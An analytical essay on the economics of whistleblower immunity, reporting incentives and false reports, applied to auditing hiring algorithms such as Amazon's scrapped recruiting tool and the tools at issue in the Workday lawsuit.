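# Whistleblower immunity and the information gap between firms and outside researchers: the economic theory and its use in auditing algorithms

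## What insiders know and what legal immunity changes

Whistleblower immunity is legal protection for people who pass on an employer's confidential information in order to report wrongdoing. It interests economists and lawyers because the people who build a product usually know things about it that regulators, auditors and academics cannot find out themselves. An engineer who gives an official evidence of what a piece of software does may be sued for it, and immunity removes that risk. Whether outsiders then learn more depends on what the engineer, the official and the firm each do next.

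Amazon's attempt to automate hiring illustrates what insiders can know. From 2014, a team there built about 500 models to score job applicants from one to five stars, and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company knew that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain") and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways, and it had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The public learned of this in October 2018 because five people who knew the project talked to Reuters, which published Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon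 said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

An applicant sees much less than an insider does. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, and been rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI features discriminate by race, age and disability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did.

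Workday denies wrongdoing and says that employers decide whom to reject. In November 2026 it told the court that applicants report the same thing, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from the nearly 500 that had not. It also said that the data the plaintiffs had obtained from it contained no ages, so their own expert had not analysed age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports both arguments. No court has found that Workday's software shares the fault Amazon's had. But Amazon's engineers had access to the models, whereas applicants see only the employer's response. If rejection letters look alike whether or not a feature was running, an applicant cannot tell from a letter whether the employer had switched it on, and even 15,000 letters do not reveal what the feature did.

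### The information gap

An *insider* here is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who learned about a firm's conduct by working for it. An *outside researcher* is an academic, journalist, auditor or evaluator who studies the firm's product without an employee's access. The *information gap* is the difference between what insiders know about a product or practice and what outsiders can infer about it. Economists call this information asymmetry, and policy writers have adopted the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI developers, who know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed.

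The definition covers ignorance of both hidden facts about what the product does, such as penalizing a word, and hidden actions by the firm. Hidden actions include which tests the firm ran, what it found, and how long it carried on despite the results.

Outsiders have a fair chance of discovering hidden facts, because these leave traces in a product's outputs. A *black-box audit* looks for such traces by feeding inputs to a system and studying the outputs. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sonia Katyal, 2019) recounts the case of an Italian programmer who may have conspired with officials and seven companies to shorten the yellow phase of traffic lights. An unusually high number of red-light tickets revealed the scheme without anyone needing the source code. But the ticket counts could not have shown who had agreed to what, and if the programmer had shortened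 the yellow phase by slightly less, perhaps nobody would have looked.

The distinction also matters in court. Under US age discrimination law, a plaintiff can win without proving intent by showing a significant disparity between groups, naming a practice and showing that it caused the disparity. Mobley's case is going ahead on that kind of theory, and the judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. Intent depends on what people at a company knew and chose, so the evidence for it consists largely of hidden actions, which a rejected applicant has almost no way to discover.

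Insiders don't know everything, though. Workday says that two different companies built the three features now in dispute, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. An engineer at the vendor might know exactly how a score is calculated but not how any employer used it.

### What keeps the gap open

The law maintains the information gap between firms and outside researchers. Contracts and trade secret law stop information from leaving firms, and computer misuse law has deterred researchers from collecting it themselves.

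Many technology companies use broad nondisclosure agreements. They reinforce them with limits on internal access and surveillance that can extend to keystrokes and mouse movements, as the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba describes in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023). Christopher Wylie broke such an agreement to tell the Guardian how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. According to Bloch-Wehba, no statute would have protected him if the consultancy had sued to enforce the agreement. Employees' beliefs about these agreements may matter as much as whether a court would enforce them. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) quote an AI company employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements" anyway.

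Trade secret law protects information that is not generally known, that is valuable for that reason, and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. Software firms rely heavily on it, Katyal explains, because Supreme Court rulings have cut back software patents and copyright covers only the exact expression of a program. Outsiders cannot check whether a piece of code deserves the protection without reading it, and the protection stops them from reading it, so a firm can simply assert that it has a secret. Katyal also describes how the voting machine maker Diebold refused in 2005 to lodge its source code with an agent approved by North Carolina's elections board and, after a series of court battles, withdrew from the state.

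The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, deterred outside researchers. On one reading, it made breaching a website's terms of service a crime, so researchers who set up fake profiles to test whether a job site treated people differently by race or gender risked prison. Four researchers challenged the law, and in 2018 a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Sessions* that scraping public pages mostly fell outside the Act but creating fictitious accounts did not. That distinction is awkward for auditors of hiring sites, who rely on fake accounts to change one trait of an applicant while holding the rest fixed.

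### Four devices that are easy to confuse

Disclosure immunity is one of four legal devices that people tend to run together. A rough sum helps to keep them apart. Suppose an insider has seen a violation and will report it if

$$m + r > \ell + s + c$$

Here $m$ is the value the insider places on putting the matter right (a clear conscience, other people's safety) and $r$ is any payment for reporting. On the other side, $\ell$ is the expected loss from a lawsuit or prosecution for the disclosure itself, $s$ is the expected punishment for the insider's own part in the wrongdoing, and $c$ is the expected loss from retaliation by the employer. Each device changes a different term.

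| Device | What it does | Effect on the sum | An existing US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure immunity | Bars lawsuits and prosecutions for passing protected information to a permitted recipient | Removes $\ell$ | Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, for disclosures in confidence to officials and attorneys |
| Leniency | Reduces or cancels the punishment of an insider who took part and reports it | Lowers $s$ | Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004, which spares a cooperating cartel member triple damages |
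| Anti-retaliation protection | Bans dismissal and other punishment for reporting, with remedies if it happens | Lowers $c$ | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for employees who report corporate fraud |
| Reward | Pays the whistleblower, usually a share of the penalty | Adds $r$ | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for original information that leads to successful securities enforcement |

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which device a law uses. Suppose an insider took no part in the violation and has no prospect of payment. Let $m$ be 50, the expected loss from a lawsuit 40 and the expected loss from retaliation 30. The insider keeps quiet because the expected losses total 70, which is more than 50. Immunity removes the 40, so the insider reports. But if the expected loss from retaliation is 60, the insider keeps quiet even with immunity. Only protection against retaliation, or a reward of more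 than 10, would then change the decision. Leniency would not help, because this insider took no part in the violation.

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "immunity" for two different things. When Depoorter and De Mot (2004) write in *Whistle Blowing* that resolving information asymmetries in fraud cases often takes a promise of immunity, they mean leniency for witnesses who took part in the fraud. An engineer who merely noticed what a hiring model does needs the freedom to hand over material that belongs to the employer. Statutes add to the confusion by combining different measures. Dodd-Frank, for example, pays whistleblowers and also forbids retaliation against them.

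The sum is crude because it treats its terms as independent, when payment may change how an insider feels about reporting. Katyal cites experimental surveys in which Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked some 2,000 employees what they would do about a scheme to defraud the government. They concluded that a reward may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when misconduct provokes a strong moral reaction, and that money has more influence when the misconduct seems minor. A reward can also tempt people to report violations that never happened, which Givati's model in *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) takes into account. Immunity appeals to Katyal partly because an employee who stands to gain nothing else will presumably come forward only with reason to suspect a violation.

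### Katyal's claim and what it needs

Katyal's argument about algorithms relies on the first device in the table. She wrote in 2019 that the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to the people who are in theory most likely to understand an algorithm's effects, "thereby reducing the information asymmetry that outside researchers may face." Wilson and colleagues make a similar case for whistleblower protections at AI companies in general.

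Katyal did not model the claim, but referred readers in a footnote to Heyes and Kapur's *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009) for the general economics. Heyes and Kapur start from competing theories of why employees report, and ask how readily a regulator should pursue tip-offs and how severely it should punish the wrongdoers it catches that way. Katyal's claim concerns a different policy, protecting insiders from trade secret suits, and its effect on what outside researchers learn.

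Most of Katyal's evidence comes from other fields. Employee tips led to the initial detection of nearly 40 percent of fraud cases, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits and 13.4 percent for management review. These figures are good evidence that staff know about fraud, but weaker evidence that they know about biased software. An accountant who finds a false invoice usually knows what it is, whereas Katyal concedes that people can learn very little about an algorithm's effects from reading its code, and that employees may not know whether what they see is unlawful. The figures also don't separate the effect of immunity from everything else that makes people report.

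The statute also fits the claim awkwardly, because the immunity does not cover disclosures to academics or journalists, as Katyal acknowledges. Outside researchers can therefore benefit only indirectly, from what an investigation or lawsuit makes public. The immunity would not have protected the people who described Amazon's models to Reuters from liability for any trade secrets they disclosed.

For the claim to hold, three conditions have to be met:

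1. Insiders speak. The probability that an insider reports a violation when there is one, the *true-report rate* ($q$), has to rise once the threat of a lawsuit is gone. In the sum above, that happens only for people whom the lawsuit alone was holding back.
2. The recipients believe them, and have reason to. That depends on the *false-report rate* ($f$), the probability that an insider reports a violation when there is none. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction* (2014), point out that good information can get lost among poor tips. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) likewise treats attracting tips and processing them as separate problems.
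3. Firms do not undo the gain. Katyal foresaw that a company might respond to the immunity by confining its algorithms to the most loyal employees, and quotes a lawyer's remark that "individuals cannot disclose if they have no access to the information."

The last condition shows that the information gap, as defined, can shrink without outsiders learning anything. If a firm stops testing its hiring model for bias, or keeps the results from its own engineers, the gap narrows because insiders know less. Immunity has done what Katyal hoped only if outsiders can infer more than they could before.

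## When an insider decides to report

How many insiders immunity brings forward depends on what else a report would cost them and on what they hope it will achieve.

### The reporting rule

For an insider who took no part in the wrongdoing, the term $s$ drops out of the earlier sum. The insider reports if

$$m + r \ge \ell + c$$

Here $m$ is again the moral benefit, measured in money. The reward $r$, the liability $\ell$ and the cost of retaliation $c$ are expected values, so each is an amount multiplied by the chance that the insider will receive or lose it. Retaliation includes a damaged career and hostile colleagues as well as lost pay. Anonymity lowers $c$, as anti-retaliation protection does, because the employer doesn't know whom to punish.

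The insider estimates all four amounts, so a statute won't affect decisions at a company where nobody has heard of it, however generous its terms.

Take an invented case. Among the people who might learn of a violation, the moral benefit ranges evenly from 0 to $500,000, and there is no reward. Anyone who reports has a 30% chance of losing $400,000 in a lawsuit, which makes the expected liability $120,000. Retaliation costs another $200,000. Reporting therefore costs $320,000, and only insiders whose moral benefit is at least that large will do it. The true-report rate is

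$$q = \frac{500{,}000 - 320{,}000}{500{,}000} = 0.36$$

Full immunity removes the $120,000, so the threshold falls to $200,000 and the true-report rate rises to 60%. The people who change their minds are the 24% whose moral benefit lies between the two thresholds. Another 36% would have reported anyway, and 40% still keep quiet. Other changes to the law can be put through the same calculation:

| Change | Net cost of reporting | Share of insiders who report |
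|---|---|---|
| None | $320,000 | 36% |
| Immunity that halves the expected liability, because insiders only half trust it | $260,000 | 48% |
| Protection that halves the cost of retaliation | $220,000 | 56% |
| Full immunity | $200,000 | 60% |
| A reward with an expected value of $120,000 | $200,000 | 60% |
| Full immunity, and half the cost of retaliation | $100,000 | 80% |

Retaliation limits the effect of immunity. If retaliation cost an insider $400,000, the total cost of reporting would be $520,000 and nobody would report. Full immunity would raise the reporting rate only to 20%. If retaliation cost more than $500,000, immunity would make no difference.

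For convenience, the example assumes that moral benefit is spread evenly across employees, so every $5,000 off the cost of reporting adds one percentage point to the share who report, wherever the cost starts. Real workforces are probably less even. If most people in a firm care only a little about the violation, very few of them stay silent solely because of the lawsuit.

### When several people know

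More than one person usually knows about a product's faults. Reuters had five sources on Amazon's hiring models. If three insiders each decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

$$1 - 0.64^3 = 0.74 \text{ without immunity}, \qquad 1 - 0.40^3 = 0.94 \text{ with it}$$

With ten insiders, the first figure is already 99%. By this arithmetic, immunity matters most when very few people share a secret and hardly matters when a whole engineering team knows it.

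But insiders may not decide independently. Someone who simply wants the wrongdoing to stop gets the same result if a colleague reports it, and avoids the lawsuit and the retaliation. So the moral benefit of reporting has to be multiplied by the chance that nobody else will. Suppose that all three insiders think this way, and that none of them can see what the others have done. Each reports only if their moral benefit exceeds some cutoff, *x*. For an insider exactly at the cutoff, the benefit multiplied by the chance that both colleagues keep quiet equals the cost of reporting:

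$$x \times \left(\frac{x}{500{,}000}\right)^2 = 320{,}000$$

The solution is about $431,000. Each of the three insiders then reports with a probability of 14%, and the chance that at least one of them reports is 36%, the same as if only one person had known. With immunity, that chance rises to 60%, which is also the same as with a single insider.

An experiment suggests that the real effect can be worse. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which one player divided a pot of money among others, only some of whom knew its size. When the pot was small, these insiders gained by revealing its size, because the uninformed players might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. When it was large, only altruism could explain telling them. Close to 60% of insiders told when nobody else could. When a second insider could also tell,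 the share fell to 20% for large pots but did not fall for small ones. If two insiders each tell with a probability of 20%, and they decide independently, at least one tells 36% of the time, well below the rate for a single insider.

So the altruistic motive weakened when other people were present. A reward that goes only to the person who reports should be less affected by the presence of others, since an insider doesn't earn it when a colleague reports.

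Colleagues also affect whether a report succeeds. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a British hospital where managers judge a report partly by how many staff back it. The whistleblower gains $B$ if managers uphold the report, suffers a punishment $P$ if they reject it, and pays a personal cost $k$ either way. If the chance that they uphold it is $\pi$, reporting is worthwhile when

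$$\pi B \ge (1 - \pi)P + k$$

If $B$ is 300, $P$ is 200 and $k$ is 20, the whistleblower needs at least a 44% chance of success. If the law halves the punishment, 30% is enough. More people then report, but managers have no new reason to believe them. This is why Ercole finds that employment protection can increase reporting without changing the rate at which managers uphold reports.

Staff who might back the report also lose standing if managers reject it, so each wants to know that enough others will join in. Giving evidence can also expose their own conduct to scrutiny. Ercole's model has not been fitted to hospital data. In one of the cases that prompted it, consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital reported a nurse over the deaths of newborns. Executives sent them into mediation with her and made them apologise to her in writing.

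### What the insider wants to achieve

Waiting for a colleague to report makes sense only for some motives. An insider who wants a clear conscience cannot get one from somebody else's report. Heyes and Kapur modelled such differences by turning each theory of why employees report into a simple rule of behaviour and working out the regulator's best policy under it. *Whistleblowing*, a review of the field by Bigus and Momsen (2023), lists the three motives: clearing one's conscience, maximising social welfare and imposing costs on the employer.

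Heyes and Kapur conclude that the best policy depends on which theory is right. It generally involves neither the heaviest possible penalties nor routine pursuit of complaints, even when pursuing them costs the regulator nothing.

That is surprising under the standard economics of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker in the 1960s and says that authorities deter crime by raising the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment. If neither cost anything, there would seem to be little reason to limit them. But whistleblowers also respond to the penalty, so changing it changes the chance that the regulator hears of the crime.

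The three motives for reporting can call for different policies. If an insider acts from conscience and finds relief simply in telling the regulator, neither the size of the fine nor the regulator's response affects the decision to report. The regulator can then raise fines without losing tips, and can take no action on minor complaints without discouraging people who have serious ones.

A larger fine can discourage an insider who cares about social welfare from reporting a violation, because the fine also harms innocent colleagues. Suppose the insider values stopping the violation at $300,000, would personally lose $200,000 by reporting it, and believes that every dollar of the fine costs colleagues 20 cents in lost jobs and pay. With a $400,000 fine, the harm to colleagues is $80,000, so reporting has a net benefit of $220,000. This exceeds the insider's personal loss, so the insider reports.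 With a $1 million fine, the harm is $200,000 and the net benefit is only $100,000, so the insider stays silent and the firm pays no fine.

A heavier fine gives an insider who wants to hurt the employer more reason to report. Suppose each dollar of the fine is worth 50 cents to this insider, who would lose $200,000 by reporting. A guaranteed fine of $400,000 is just enough to produce a report, and so is a 40% chance of a $1 million fine. A regulator with heavy fines could therefore pursue fewer than half of such tips and still receive them. Pursuing every tip would be a bad policy even if investigations were free, because employees with a grudge would have a reason to report trivial breaches, and firms would pay huge penalties for them.

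A regulator has to choose one policy for a workforce in which all three motives occur, sometimes in the same person. The best available data on how common each motive is come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker. They drew 30 whistleblowers at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news articles and academic work and filling in 58 fields.

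At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had some moral motive and at least ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. Money played a part in eight cases, and only one person clearly hoped for social standing. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and recorded a motive only when the evidence was good. They also cite a study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who had reported drug companies through lawsuits that could earn them a share of the money recovered. These people still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though these motives were also self-reported.

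Beri and Baker describe serious limits to the sample. It contains only famous whistleblowers whose tips succeeded, and it has just 30 cases, nearly three quarters of them American. The researchers looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but could not include violations that nobody reported. Moral motives may therefore be much rarer among insiders in general than among famous whistleblowers. Under the rule, the people in the sample have values of $m$ at the top of the range, while immunity changes the decisions of people in the middle.

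Other evidence suggests that conscience is not the only motive, because insiders also care about what follows from a report. Katyal lists confidence that the organisation would deal with the wrongdoing among the influences on reporting, along with the seriousness of the allegation and a wish to put the organisation on the right track. In the laboratory experiment described in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), participants were willing to report when punishment for misconduct was severe and certain. This result is equally consistent with wanting the wrongdoer to suffer and wanting the wrongdoing to stop. It does not settle whether a fine can be so heavy that it discourages reporting.

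### When payment helps

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who specialises in whistleblower cases and so has a stake in the matter, thinks moral motives get too much attention. In *Why Whistleblowing Works*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that the vast majority of potential whistleblowers are rational economic actors. On this view, a reward law succeeds only if it guarantees payment to everyone who qualifies, because few people would risk a good career for money that an official may choose to withhold.

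The chance of payment matters as much as the amount. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and in 2023 it paid one person $279 million. But according to Beri and Baker, it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. The awards for 2022 averaged about $2.2 million. A one in 530 chance of that much is worth some $4,000, far too little to replace immunity in the example above. An insider with solid documents would have much better odds than the average tipster. The calculation mainly shows that putting $279 million into the rule would overstate the reward an insider can expect.

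The most careful evidence on how money interacts with other motives comes from an experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020). The 471 participants, at a Californian university, played either members of the public or members of firms, each with a manager and two employees. A manager could "break the law" to double a fund that the firm's members shared, at a cost of $1 to each of six members of the public. The employees therefore profited from the offence. Each employee decided in advance whether to report it if it happened. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

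Butler and colleagues then varied three things. Some employees received $5 for reporting, which gave them a net gain of $2.50. Some knew that members of the public would be able to send them a smiling or frowning face afterwards. And in some sessions the public knew that the manager's offence had cost them money, whereas in others they did not. These are the shares of employees who chose to report:

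| | No reward, no faces | Reward, no faces | Faces, no reward | Reward and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Rewards made a large difference in three of the four comparisons. They had no effect when the public knew about its losses but could not respond. Butler and colleagues had not expected this and could only guess at the reason. Perhaps people feel a stronger duty to report harm when they know the victims are aware of it, and payment weakens that feeling.

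Public scrutiny could lower or raise reporting. When the public did not know that it had lost money, the prospect of being judged reduced reporting by an estimated 16 percentage points, probably because employees expected to be seen as snitches. When the public knew and there was a reward, scrutiny raised reporting from 21% to 57%. The researchers had expected paid whistleblowers to look greedy and to gain less from public approval, but they found no sign of this.

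A job applicant who cannot tell why a hiring system rejected them is in much the same position as the public in the experiment when it did not know about its losses. The experiment suggests that insiders who know about a fault in such a system would be more likely to report it if paid, and would prefer the public not to learn their names. This evidence is limited, though. Each of the eight groups had about 26 employees, the stakes were a few dollars, and nobody had to go back to work for the manager they had reported. The offence was also certain and reporting it always led to a fine, so participants had no reason to doubt that a report would lead to action.

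Feldman and Lobel's warning that payment can backfire is based on people's answers about a hypothetical fraud. Later experiments have had mixed results. Bigus and Momsen describe one by Andon and colleagues in which a reward made people more willing to report, especially when they thought the misconduct was serious. If it was serious enough, however, most intended to report with or without payment. In another, by Lee and colleagues, rewards made American accountants more willing to report accounting fraud inside their firm and German accountants less willing. Lee and colleagues attributed the difference to a strong duty of loyalty to employers in Germany and a historical distrust of informers there.

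Motives are harder to separate in field data, but the data come from people who risked their careers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers all 216 reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 18% of them. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, people who expose fraud against the US government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds where they could claim such a reward and 14% where they could not.

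The money may not explain the whole difference, because frauds against the government also differ from other frauds in other ways. They may leave better documents behind, or be easier for an ordinary employee to recognise. The study also covers only frauds that somebody discovered. Still, Dyck and colleagues show that money helps to explain who exposes fraud when real jobs are at risk, which laboratory studies cannot establish.

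Payment also affects when people report. Depoorter and De Mot point out that a reward tied to the sum recovered grows as the fraud does, so an insider may gain by waiting. Competition from other insiders should shorten the wait, but fear of stigma and of losing job opportunities holds them back too. But Bigus and Momsen cite a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which frauds lasted a median of eight months at organisations that offered rewards and 13 months at those that did not. Organisations that pay for tips may be better run, so the survey doesn't rule out delay in particular cases. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem.

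In Givati's model, a legislature cannot always overcome a high cost of reporting with a larger reward, because larger rewards also attract more false reports. The best reward rises with the insider's personal cost until that cost is too high, then drops to zero. Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan argue, in research described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, that very large rewards may also lead managers to tell their staff less.

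### What reporting costs

Retaliation is common, at least in cases that became known. Employers or colleagues retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample (the range reflects cases where the record is unclear). Harassment was the most frequent form, at 27% to 37%, followed by unjust dismissal at 20% to 30%. Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

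Some of the losses are hard to express in money. Bigus and Momsen describe a study by van der Velden and colleagues in which 85% of whistleblowers had severe or very severe anxiety, depression, distrust of others or trouble sleeping. For nearly half, the problems reached clinical levels. The study cannot show how many would have had these problems anyway, though the researchers found them about as common among whistleblowers as among cancer patients.

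Insiders can also have a financial reason to stay silent, even if no one threatens them. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, covered in the same review, found that employees were less likely to report to outsiders when their companies had granted more stock options to ordinary staff, especially unvested options. Employees who leave before their options vest forfeit them, and a scandal can make the options worthless. Disclosure immunity and a ban on dismissal don't compensate employees for a fall in the share price.

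The best field evidence suggests that people report more when retaliation would hurt them less, as the rule predicts. It comes from increases in unemployment insurance, which reduce the financial harm of losing a job but are separate from whistleblowing law. According to Bigus and Momsen, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after a significant increase in this insurance. The number of true complaints may not have risen, but the result does suggest that fear of losing an income had kept some people quiet.

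Legal protection also reduces what an insider stands to lose by reporting, though less directly, and the evidence that it encourages reporting is mixed. Bigus and Momsen knew of no non-experimental study of its effect on reporting. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, protection made American accountants, but not German ones, more willing to report fraud. Wainberg and Perreault gave graduate students with auditing experience a description of a company's reporting hotline. Students who read a vivid account of possible retaliation and the protection against it were less willing to report, apparently because the text meant to reassure them also alerted them to the risks. A notice about immunity that describes lawsuits at length could conceivably discourage reporting too.

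There is much less evidence about the legal risk that disclosure immunity removes. In Beri and Baker's data, fear of legal consequences was clearly present in five cases, clearly absent in 12 and unclear in 13. Fear of retaliation was clearly present in 13 cases and clearly absent in five. In at least 12, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. If those proportions held for insiders generally, immunity would persuade fewer people to report than would protection against retaliation or a regulator known for following up on tips.

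Patterns in a list of famous whistleblowers may not hold more generally, because the list omits anyone whom the threat of a lawsuit silenced completely. It also omits anyone whom the fear of dismissal silenced, and it is not obvious which group is larger. The balance between the two fears probably also varies by industry. Software engineers who have signed broad nondisclosure agreements may worry more about lawsuits than the nuclear engineers and intelligence officers in the sample, and those who can easily find another job may worry less about dismissal. For such people, expected liability could be most of what deters them from reporting, and immunity would then make more of a difference.

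## What a report or a silence tells an outsider

Immunity can lead more insiders to report, but outsiders may learn no more than before if too many of the extra reports are false. What an outsider learns from a report or a silence depends on how often insiders report real violations, how often they report violations that never happened, and how likely a violation seemed beforehand.

### Updating on a report and on silence

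Let $p$ be the outsider's estimate of the probability of a violation before anyone has said anything. The outsider here is whoever would receive a report, usually an official. A true report has probability $pq$ and a false one has probability $(1-p)f$. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of a violation after a report is the true reports' share of all reports:

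$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)f}$$

Silence works the same way. Insiders stay silent about a real violation with probability $1-q$, and about a law-abiding firm with probability $1-f$, so

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 1,000 similar firms each have one insider who would know about a violation, and 100 of the firms break the law, so $p$ is 10%. Before immunity, the true-report rate is 36%, as in the earlier example, and 1% of insiders at law-abiding firms report a violation anyway. The official receives 36 true reports and 9 false ones, so a report raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 80%. Of the 955 firms where nobody reports, 64 are breaking the law, so silence lowers the probability to 6.7%.

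Immunity raises the true-report rate to 60%. Suppose it also raises the false-report rate to 3%. The official now receives 60 true reports and 27 false ones, so only 69% of reports are true. A silent firm is less likely to be an offender than before, since only 40 of the 913 silent firms (4.4%) are offenders.

A rise of two percentage points in the false-report rate does this much damage because law-abiding firms outnumber offenders nine to one, so an extra point on the false-report rate adds nine times as many reports as an extra point on the true-report rate. A report's credibility depends on the ratio of $q$ to $f$, which has fallen from 36 to 20. The false-report rate would have had to stay below 1.7% to keep reports as credible as before.

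Whether the official knows more overall is a separate matter. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is the variance, the probability of yes multiplied by the probability of no. It starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Before immunity it becomes 0.16 after a report and about 0.063 after silence. (A report makes the official less certain than before, because 80% is further from certainty than 10% was.) Since reports come from 4.5% of firms and silence from the rest, the average is about 0.067, which is 26% lower than 0.09. In general, the share of the uncertainty that reports and silences resolve is

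$$\frac{p(1-p)(q-f)^2}{\rho(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = pq + (1-p)f$$

where $\rho$ is the overall chance of a report. If insiders were as likely to report an innocent firm as a guilty one, $q-f$ would be zero and the official would learn nothing from either a report or its absence.

| | False-report rate | Chance of a violation after a report | Chance of a violation after silence | Share of uncertainty resolved |
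|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before immunity ($q$ = 36%) | 1% | 80% | 6.7% | 26% |
| After immunity ($q$ = 60%) | 1% | 87% | 4.3% | 49% |
| | 3% | 69% | 4.4% | 37% |
| | 6% | 53% | 4.5% | 26% |
| | 10% | 40% | 4.7% | 18% |

With a false-report rate of 3%, immunity is still a clear improvement, raising the share from 26% to 37%. The gain disappears at about 6%, and at higher rates the official would be better informed without immunity. Nearly all of the harm comes from reports becoming less informative, because false reports hardly affect what the official can infer from silence.

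The result also depends on how common violations are. With the report rates from the main example (36% and 1% before immunity, 60% and 3% after it), the share resolved rises only from 9.1% to 9.3% if 1% of firms break the law, but from 25% to 42% if 30% do. Nan, Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Whistleblowing bounties and informational effects*, similarly find that a regulator using rewards for reporting fraud should encourage more reporting when fraud already seemed likely and when insiders are better informed. In a summary by Tang's university, HKUST (2024), the researchers suggest raising rewards for reports about firms that are more prone to fraud, or during economic booms.

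An outsider can take silence as a sign of compliance only if they know that an insider could have seen a violation and felt free to report it, because threats can also keep insiders silent. Silence is also less informative to the public than to officials, because lawsuits that whistleblowers bring under the False Claims Act mostly stay secret for about two years while the Justice Department investigates (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*). An academic who has heard nothing about a firm may therefore be unaware of a lawsuit already filed against it.

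### Lying for a reward

The 3% in the example is made up, and the conclusion depends on it. One influence on the real figure is how well lying pays. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model a firm that decides whether to break the law and an employee who sees what it does and can take it to court. If the court convicts the firm, the employee collects a reward $R$. If the court clears it, the employee pays a penalty $D$ for fabricating the claim. Retaliation costs the employee $C$ in either case. (The capitals are full amounts, not expected values.)

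Courts make mistakes. Let $a$ be the probability that the court convicts an innocent firm and $b$ the probability that it clears a guilty one, both less than a half. An employee of a guilty firm gains by reporting if

$$(1-b)R - bD - C > 0$$

and an employee of an innocent firm gains by lying if

$$aR - (1-a)D - C > 0$$

Suppose retaliation costs $200,000, the penalty is $300,000 and the court gets 20% of cases wrong in each direction. Honest reporting then pays once the reward exceeds $325,000, while lying pays only above $2.2 million. A legislature could set any reward between those amounts to encourage true reports without encouraging false ones. If the court gets 40% of cases wrong, the range shrinks to between $533,000 and $950,000, and if it gets half of them wrong, no reward encourages only true reports.

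Buccirossi and colleagues show that a reward equal to the penalty plus twice the cost of retaliation works for any court better than that. In this example, the reward would be $700,000. Severe retaliation therefore requires large rewards, which in turn require heavy penalties on liars. Few employees could pay a penalty of several hundred thousand dollars, so they conclude that a generous reward scheme needs the threat of criminal punishment. They also warn against introducing such schemes in countries with unreliable courts.

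A stricter standard of proof guards against false reports but can also discourage honest ones. A court that demands stronger evidence convicts fewer innocent firms but clears more guilty ones. Suppose it cuts wrongful convictions from 20% to 5%, and wrongful acquittals rise from 20% to 45%. Lying is no longer worthwhile, but honest reporting now needs a reward of more than $609,000. A reward of $400,000, which was enough under the old standard, would no longer persuade an honest employee to report. Only greater accuracy, which reduces both kinds of mistake, helps honest employees and hurts liars.

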